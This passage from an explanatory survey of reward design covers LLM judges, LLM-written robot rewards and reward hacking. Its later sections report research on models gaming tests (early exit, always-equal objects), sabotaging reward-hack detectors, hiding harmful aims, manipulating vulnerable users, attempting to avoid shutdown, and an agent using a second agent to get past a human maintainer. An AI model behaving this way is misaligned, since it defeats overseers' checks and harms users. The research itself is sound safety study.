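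Developers can also train a judge specifically for this work. WebRL, a 2024 system that Dai and colleagues compared with ProRe, trained web agents with a learned judge of outcomes and practice tasks that changed as the agent developed. Like *DeepSeekMath*'s reward model, such a judge has to remain accurate as the policy's outputs change.

Sun and colleagues trained a judge called OS-Shepherd on nearly 100,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on the false successes it still got wrong. On the hard recordings, the version with 9 billion parameters caught 58% of the failures, up from 14% before training, but its acceptance of real successes fell from 98% to 66%. The team estimates that 51,200 judgments for a training run would cost $68 with this model and about $2,300 with GPT-5.5. The judge also improved on three other benchmarks that the team had not used in training.

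The training labels came from other judges, not people. The team kept only the attempts on which almost all of the strong judges agreed. This removes doubtful cases, but the team also found that the same attempts tend to fool different strong judges. A failure that convinced all of them would have been kept and labelled a success.

### Corecraft: does the trained agent work elsewhere?

A reward can be reliable in one piece of software and still produce an agent that is useful only there. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a trained agent's skills transferred to other tasks. The paper comes from Surge AI, which supplies training data and environments to AI developers and so benefits if customers believe that good environments produce agents with general skills.

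Corecraft simulates the customer-support department of a fictional computer parts shop. It has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and warranty policies, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each one. A criterion might require the agent to notice that a customer's power supply is too weak for the graphics card.

The team trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the shop. A language-model judge applied the rubric to each final response. The reward was the share of criteria met, which is the *Rubrics as Rewards* formula with equal weights. The team updated the model with a version of GRPO. The table shows the results after one pass through the tasks.

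| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

On the held-out Corecraft tasks, an attempt had to meet every criterion to pass. The gain is large, but the tasks come from the same shop as the training tasks and use the same kind of rubric. The retail test is closer to an outside check, although it also involves customer service. Toolathlon is the best evidence of transfer, because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, and it checks results by execution. The model solved 19 of its 108 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10. It also took 33 turns per task instead of 28, and the team thinks it was checking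 its work more thoroughly.

The judge scored only the final response, so the reward has the same weakness as in the restaurant example. This works fairly well when the task is to find something out, because the agent can rarely name the right part or price without looking it up. But when the task is to process a return, the agent could earn credit for saying it had done so even if it hadn't. Mehta and colleagues argue that specific, factual criteria make the judge reliable, but they didn't measure its errors. The gains on Toolathlon show that the agent learned more than how to write convincing reports, but they don't show how often the trained agent makes false ones.

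Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to varied tasks, expert rubrics and realistic work, but their experiment can't separate the effects of these from each other or from general practice with tools. They would have to train the same model in the same shop with a different reward, such as a program that checks the shop's database after each attempt, to measure the effect of the rubrics, and keep the reward but simplify the shop to measure the effect of realism. They leave such comparisons, and tests on other models, to future work. Corecraft therefore shows that an agent trained with a judged reward can improve on unfamiliar software, but not whether that reward works better than another would in the same environment.

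## Eureka and NetHack: language-model rewards for robots and games

In all the cases so far, the policy was a language model. A policy that controls a robot hand or plays a video game is usually a much smaller neural network that turns sensor readings or a picture of the game into the next movement. It may need billions of steps of practice, far too many for a language model to judge each one. Instead, a developer can have the language model write a reward program that then runs without it, or use a sample of the language model's judgments to train a scorer that needs less compute.

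### Eureka: a language model writes the reward program

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward programs for simulated robots. The team came from the chip company NVIDIA and three universities. Their system searches for a good reward as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward code. The source code shows which variables a reward could use, such as the positions of the fingertips.
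2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward programs. Some of them don't run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 did.
3. The software trains a separate policy with each working program.
4. A fitness function, which people wrote, measures how well each policy does the task. The system keeps the program that produced the best policy.
5. The software summarises that policy's training in text, listing how its fitness and each component of its reward changed over time.
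6. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revised programs.

Each search has five rounds and can train up to 80 policies. The team ran five searches per task. The summary matters because a fitness score alone doesn't show which part of a reward needs changing. For example, if the value of the smooth-movement component stays the same throughout training, GPT-4 can rescale or replace that component. When the summary contained only the fitness score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

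Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

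Both kinds of reward used the same training settings, which favours the human rewards because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the settings for them. But Eureka had the advantage of choosing its program from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function that measured the final result. The human designers probably tried several versions too, but not hundreds.

Eureka's search can't work without a human-written fitness function, even though the "U" in its name stands for "universal". For the 20 two-handed tasks, this function only records whether the robot succeeded. That makes it much easier to write than a full reward, which also has to guide a policy that is still far from succeeding. Eureka therefore automates turning a measure of success into a reward that a policy can learn from.

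The measure can also be wrong. For a humanoid robot learning to run, the team replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments on how the robot moved. A search that measured only speed would have rejected the resulting policy, because its forward speed was 5.58 instead of 7.53, but 15 of 20 people preferred its more stable gait.

### LEARN-Opt: removing the human measure

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to automate the performance measure as well. Their system, LEARN-Opt, receives a written description of the robot and its task instead of source code. A language model writes the candidate rewards, as in Eureka. The model also proposes a performance measure and writes two programs, one to apply the measure and one to rank the candidates. The system generates the measure and programs three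 times to create three "analyzers", which vote on the best candidate in each round.

The team ran LEARN-Opt and a newer version of Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. They then trained new policies with each final reward and evaluated them with human-made measures. The table shows results on random seeds that the search had not used.

| Task and measure | Original human reward | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
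|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Hover: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged robot: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| Open a cabinet: share of steps with it open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

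On average, the rewards from LEARN-Opt and Eureka were worse than the original reward on every task. LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the original on four tasks, and Eureka's best beat it on three. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that developers need to run such a system several times and keep the best result.

But the researchers used the human-made measures to identify the best of the ten final rewards. LEARN-Opt's analyzers choose among candidates within a run, and the researchers didn't test whether they could also choose among the final rewards. A developer with no measure of success might therefore get a reward closer to the average than to the best. The human-made measures also helped when LEARN-Opt used them during its search. The four-legged robot's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the average hovering error fell from 0.75 to 0.46, although the pole-balancing result got worse.

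The written descriptions contain some human specification too. The pole-balancing description defines "upright" as a pole angle of zero, and the human measure is the squared difference from zero. Cardenoso and Caarls adapted these descriptions from existing documentation and the environments' source code, so LEARN-Opt did not have to work out what success meant from the task alone.

### ONI: labelling messages in NetHack

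NetHack is a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monster and a new map for every game. A player may take thousands of steps to reach a goal, so a policy that is rewarded only at the goal may never get a reward. But the game describes events in short messages, such as "You find a hidden passage", and a language model can judge whether such an event is good for the player.

*Motif* (2023) used a language model's judgments as an additional reward for training a policy. The language model compared pairs of messages from the game, and a smaller reward model learned to predict its preferences and supplied the reward. The messages came from an agent that had already trained for a billion steps with the game's score as its reward, so the method relied on an existing reward to collect its data.

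The ONI system, which Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, avoids this by labelling messages while the agent plays. In the simplest version, the language model Llama 3.1 8B marks a message as helpful or unhelpful, and the software stores the label in a table. When the message appears again, the agent gets an extra reward of 1 or 0:

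total reward = task reward + β × extra reward

The constant β weights the extra reward and was 0.5 on the tasks with rare rewards. Labelling runs in parallel with play, without pausing the game. Over two billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, the language model labelled about 810,000 messages, or roughly 0.04% of what the agent saw.

Another version trains a small classifier on the labels, so it can also score messages the language model has not labelled. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, the classifier version worked about as well as before, but the table version got much worse.

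The team tested ONI on the game's score and on three tasks with rare rewards: reaching the third level's staircase, reaching the fourth's, and finding a character called the Oracle. An agent trained only on the task reward did reasonably well on the score but failed at the other three. ONI with the classifier matched Motif on everything except finding the Oracle, without using the billion steps of earlier play that Motif required.

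A simpler method, which rewarded messages that shared words with a written goal, did almost as well as ONI on these tasks. But it produced nearly identical agents for the opposite goals "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold", because the two contain almost the same words. With the language model's labels, one agent collected more gold and the other killed more monsters.

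### Repeated messages and a hallucinated Oracle

An extra reward for good news could lead an agent to trigger the same message repeatedly instead of playing well. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* that Motif discourages this by dividing the reward by N³, where N is the number of times the observation has occurred in the current game. The second occurrence earns an eighth of the first reward, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Even endless repetition would earn only about 20% more than the first occurrence alone, since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … approaches 1.20.

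Klissarov and colleagues also tried removing the counter and telling the language model to disfavour repetitive play instead. This worked when the model judged sequences of events from the agent's current behaviour, but performance collapsed when the model judged only data collected beforehand or when the reward depended on a single observation.

In the best-known exploit in this work, the agent earned the task reward without doing the task as intended, and the extra reward helped it find the trick. *Motif*'s agent was supposed to travel down to the Oracle, who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon in the standard game.

 

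*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the agent instead learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate. During hallucination, every monster on the screen changes its appearance at random at each step. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that judged the task recorded a success because it checked only the symbol next to the agent.

The fault here was in the checking code, as it was in the Connections puzzle, and not in the language model's reward. *Motif* reports that an agent trained on that reward alone played much as a person would, killing more monsters and surviving longer. *Motif* calls the failure "misalignment by composition" because it arose only when the two rewards were combined. The language model's reward probably made the agent explore widely enough to find a rare trick. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agents can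 hack the Oracle task, so ONI's lower success rate there doesn't show that its agent played worse than Motif's.

### Robot rewards from images

A camera image contains no message to label, so a robot's judge has to work from pictures. An early method, which Rocamonde and colleagues published in 2023, used CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers. As Cardenoso and Caarls describe it, the reward is the cosine similarity between the current image's list, a, and the task description's list, b:

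r = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The reward rises as the image becomes more like the description. This method needs no task-specific training, but resemblance is a crude measure of success. When Klissarov and colleagues compared four ways of getting rewards from pretrained models, similarity scores like these did worst.

Using a general vision-language model to judge success can fail too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to assemble a nut, and the model often reported success before the robot had finished. The policy learned to collect these false rewards and never completed the task.

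Two teams have since trained reward models specifically for robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) started from recordings that mostly showed successes, and created failures by pairing a recording with a different instruction or cutting it off early. Their test has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, each with a progress score from 1 to 5 that people had checked. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error of 22 models, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. But accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes, and RoboReward's error reached 1.39 on one two-armed robot.

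The team then used the rewards to train a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that were new to the reward model. Each figure is the success rate in 20 trials.

| Reward during training | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's verdicts | 75% | 90% |

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained Robometer, a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. It learned to estimate progress and to pick the better of two attempts, which let the team use failed attempts that nobody had scored. They tested it on 976 new recordings, including some from three types of robot or hand absent from its training data. Robometer scored 0.64 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47 on a scale from −1, where a model orders every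 pair of attempts wrongly, to 1, where it orders every pair correctly.

Robometer also gave better results in training. On one real-robot task, it raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, while a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward reached 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving top scores when the robot picked up the wrong object.

### When success and failure rise together

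In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Robometer has the same weakness. They trained policies in simulation to open the middle of several drawers, then tested them on a physical robot. For comparison, they trained other policies using the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

| Reward during training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
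|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer worked. A standard accuracy test would also have looked good. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures in the test were attempts that achieved little, which Robometer easily distinguished from successes.

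Under the exponential formula from *Chasing the Tail*, outcomes that score well above average become more common, which explains why both increased. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scored exactly its group's average and the drift penalty β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. Both would replace attempts that achieved little, even though Robometer scores the right drawer slightly higher than the wrong one.

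This suggests a test to run before training. Developers let the untrained policy make a few hundred attempts, label the failures involving the wrong object, and check whether these score higher than the attempts they would replace. The test was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that the robot would stack the wrong block more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. The test covers only failures the developer has thought to label.

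### Reward code and judgment compared

A reward program for the drawer task could read the middle drawer's position from the simulator. If the programmer picked the right variable, the program would never count the upper drawer as the middle one. As with the Connections checker, a developer can read the program, correct it and rerun it on old recordings with almost no compute.

Klissarov and colleagues compared reward programs with language-model judgments on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm. Only a reward model trained on the language model's preferences worked in all four. The programs' success depended heavily on whether the environment supplied suitable variables for the code to use. On the short web tasks, asking the language model directly for a score worked nearly as well as using its preferences, but it worked much less well in NetHack.

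In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole. A policy trained on the preferences of a small vision-language model succeeded only 15% of the time. Training that model on about 100 captioned images of the task improved the policy considerably, so a general judge may still need some knowledge of the task.

The two approaches also transfer differently. Eureka's search procedure worked for ten kinds of robot, but each program it wrote depends on the variables of one environment. Robometer can score a new robot without new code, but it can also make the same mistakes about drawers with every robot.

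Luo and colleagues fixed the drawer reward by combining code with judgment. After each attempt, a program moved every object in the simulator that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and Robometer scored the new images. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have opened nothing. Policies trained this way opened the right drawer in 31% of simulated attempts and the wrong one in 16%, almost the same rates as when the reward used the simulator's record. On the physical robot, the rates were 18.3% and 10.8%.

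A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The fix requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so developers who train directly on a physical robot can't use it.

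## What a model learns from exploiting its reward: School of Reward Hacks and Anthropic's coding experiment

A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer can do little harm outside that task, but a language model that exploited a test during training may later answer medical questions or manage someone's files. If learning to exploit a reward also changes how the model behaves elsewhere, the harm from a bad reward extends beyond the task it was used to train.

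Researchers had reason to suspect this from an experiment in early 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

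### Imitating harmless tricks

Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested whether exploiting a grader could have the same effect. For *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), they assembled over a thousand short tasks in which the user states how the answer will be graded and the answer exploits that rule. They filtered out examples with harmful content. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". The grading instructions in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) list other tricks that count as hacks on these tasks, such as flattering the grader instead of doing the task.

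School of Reward Hacks fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1 and two Qwen3 models to imitate answers that exploited flawed grading. The models then did the same in new tasks. Given a choice of graders, they preferred less knowledgeable ones, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that made high scores easy to get. GPT-4.1 also behaved differently on questions unrelated to grading. In some answers it fantasised about a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband or tried to avoid a shutdown. Not every model showed this wider change.

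Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, later retrained GPT-4.1 on the same data and saw the wider misalignment again. A control set of very similar examples without the exploits did not produce it, so the exploits seem to matter. But Tan and colleagues got a similar effect by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Imitation can apparently cause some misalignment even when the examples contain no harm or cheating, which makes it harder to tell what the model learned from the reward hacks.

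Small differences in the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent it from returning. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the team matched the lengths, the misalignment could return.

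None of this was reinforcement learning. The models copied answers that researchers had supplied and never earned a reward for cheating.

### Anthropic's coding experiment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from the company's own training. They chose tasks on which the model could cheat and used test programs to determine the reward.

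The team told the model about the exploits, in one version of the experiment by describing them in the prompt and in another by first training it on invented documents that discussed them. One exploit exits the program with a success code before any test runs. Another returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds.

The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests for other bad behaviour that no reward had encouraged. When the team asked the model simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. When the team had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

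After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three remedies worked better: preventing the exploits, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that the exploits were allowed. With the last remedy, the model still exploited the tests in over 99% of attempts, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

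### Why permission might help

Tan and colleagues named this remedy inoculation prompting. The developer uses the training prompts to instruct the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, then removes that instruction when people use the model.

Part of the proposed explanation is that much of the text a model learns from presents cheating as something dishonest people do. If training rewards cheating when the user wanted honest work, the model can earn more reward by becoming less honest in general. If the prompt permits the exploit, using it is just following instructions, so training is less likely to change the model in other ways.

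The other part is that training changes the model less when an instruction already makes the behaviour likely. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up a token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the token. An instruction that raises p from 1% to 90% reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.10, which makes the push about a tenth as large.

Tan and colleagues have some good evidence for this account. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts. The model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, they first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as one that mentioned Spanish directly, though a similar method had a weaker effect for capital letters.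 For insecure code, an instruction that resembled the effective one but didn't mention the flaw gave no protection.

Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in four other settings. The more strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour before training, the better it protected the model afterwards. Anthropic's account of this research adds that longer training sometimes weakened the protection. Tan and colleagues studied only imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the update also depends on each attempt's advantage, so the calculation above only partly applies.

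Giving a model permission to exploit its reward doesn't fix the reward. Tan and colleagues found that their protected models still wrote insecure code or exploited graders without the instruction. A developer training an email agent to find the right date would still have to correct a judge that accepts wrong dates.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

The remedy may also hide some of the misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models with such instructions and found that the models passed the standard tests, but an instruction worded like the original permission could bring the misalignment back, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning.

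Diluting bad data had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22% when the prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings. In another test, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat, and they could still misbehave when the prompt contained reminders of code.

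Similarly, safety training had fixed Anthropic's model in chats but not in agent work. A developer who finds a hack late in a training run and trains it away should therefore test the model on prompts like those in the run, since general safety questions may not reveal a remaining problem.

### Replications with other models

Attempts to repeat Anthropic's result with open-weight models have had mixed success. In one, researchers gave Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models similar coding tasks and exploits. All the models learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits, but wider misalignment varied between models and between repeated runs. Even in the worst run, the average misalignment rate across six tests was about 15%, and most of that came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague. Telling the models they were allowed to cheat didn't clearly reduce misalignment.

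In another attempt, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b trained on a wider range of coding tasks, without any documents or prompts about the exploits. They learned to cheat often and also cheated on some new tasks, but showed almost no wider misalignment. Both models did become misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code, so they were susceptible to the effect.

Khursheed and colleagues trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on some of the same tasks. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an honest solution can't pass. The extreme forms of misalignment stayed near zero, though the rate of harmful actions rose slightly on a test in which an agent can take them. The team also trained versions of the model to follow a written set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. These versions learned to cheat on the coding problems too, and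 monitoring models caught fewer of their hacks on one of the two benchmarks.

The difference from Anthropic's result has several possible explanations. The invented documents may have taught the model to connect cheating with bad character before it ever cheated. Learning a few exploits that always work may teach something more general than learning a wide range of them, which may teach only a collection of separate tricks. Claude may also respond differently from the other models. Nobody has established which of these explanations account for the difference, but the replications suggest that learning to cheat does not automatically lead to severe misalignment.

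There is better evidence for a narrower kind of spread, from cheating on one coding task to cheating on others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on a toy coding puzzle also cheated more on realistic programming problems. For the most affected model, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

### From test programs to judges

Anthropic's experiment used only coding tasks, with rewards that came from tests, so extending the result to a judge that scores travel plans or customer service is an inference. A policy that flatters a judge may learn something different from one that ends a program early. The effect could be worse, because the policy practises misleading a reader, or milder, because flattery is common in ordinary text and may not suggest bad character.

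*Reinforcement Learning Amplifies Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards* (Jørgenvåg, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. According to the summary in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), the team trained open-weight models by GRPO with a language model as the grader. This caused stronger misalignment than imitation of the same number of samples, and rewards that looked harmless were enough to cause misalignment. The models first needed a short round of supervised training because they rarely produced the rewarded behaviour on their own. A judged reward can therefore cause emergent misalignment. How often this happens when a policy finds a weakness the developer didn't intend is a separate question.

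In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied a more natural weakness, a judge that is too easy to please. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a Llama model to play the user and predict how satisfied that user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning that they liked advice that would harm them later. The trained model learned which users it could exploit. When an aspiring fashion model who wanted approval asked about smoking to stay thin, it told her to go for it, but it gave a cautious new parent healthier ways to manage stress.

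Larger models were safer in one setting and more harmful in the others. When models acted as life coaches and their instructions described the user as easily persuaded, larger models exploited the user less (a correlation of −0.84 with size). When models had to infer this from the user's message, larger ones exploited the user more (+0.81 for personal advice and +0.72 for politics). Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would exploit users. The results show that a judged reward can teach selective manipulation, but the team looked for harm only within the trained settings, so they don't show whether manipulation spreads to unrelated work.

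Khursheed and colleagues tested more directly whether bad behaviour spreads in a second experiment, where a judge rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, up from 8%. Its answers to plainly worded requests barely changed, partly because the training penalised harmful answers to them. Even so, the model lied more on a separate honesty test and took more harmful actions as an agent.

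A judge trained on harmful preferences in one subject can also apply them to others. Puri and Prakash trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which the harmful one counted as better. It preferred harmful advice in 88% of test pairs across eight subjects, including law and home safety, compared with none before training. Its score on a standard benchmark for reward models fell by only about five points, from 84 to 79, so a developer who downloaded it might not notice. They didn't train a policy with it, so its effect on a policy is unknown.

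Researchers have yet to test how policies that learned on their own to deceive a general-purpose judge, like those in the Meta and Yale experiment, behave on unrelated tasks.

### Two views of the stakes

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, said in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports his reasoning that training gives a model an incentive to score well rather than to help people, and that models are learning to game their grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) adds his point that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want.

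Christiano's example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent used a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. This shows that an agent can deceive people in pursuit of a goal, but not that exploiting rewards in training caused the deception.

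The opposite view is that narrow training runs, such as Kyle Corbitt's small, closely inspected ones, carry little of this risk if people inspect them. Anthropic's results support inspecting runs, since preventing the exploits also prevented the wider misalignment. A customer-service agent with a few tools also has less opportunity to do harm than a general assistant.

Small size alone offers little protection. Puri and Prakash cite emergent misalignment from imitation in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Narrow use doesn't rule out the problem that Dubiński and colleagues found either, since an agent built for one task mostly sees prompts like the ones it trained on. The safety of these runs depends mainly on someone noticing the hack and discarding the model that learned it.

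According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects fixes for reward hacks and better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He is worried about systems whose work people can no longer check, unlike the answers that Corbitt's customers can read and judge for themselves.
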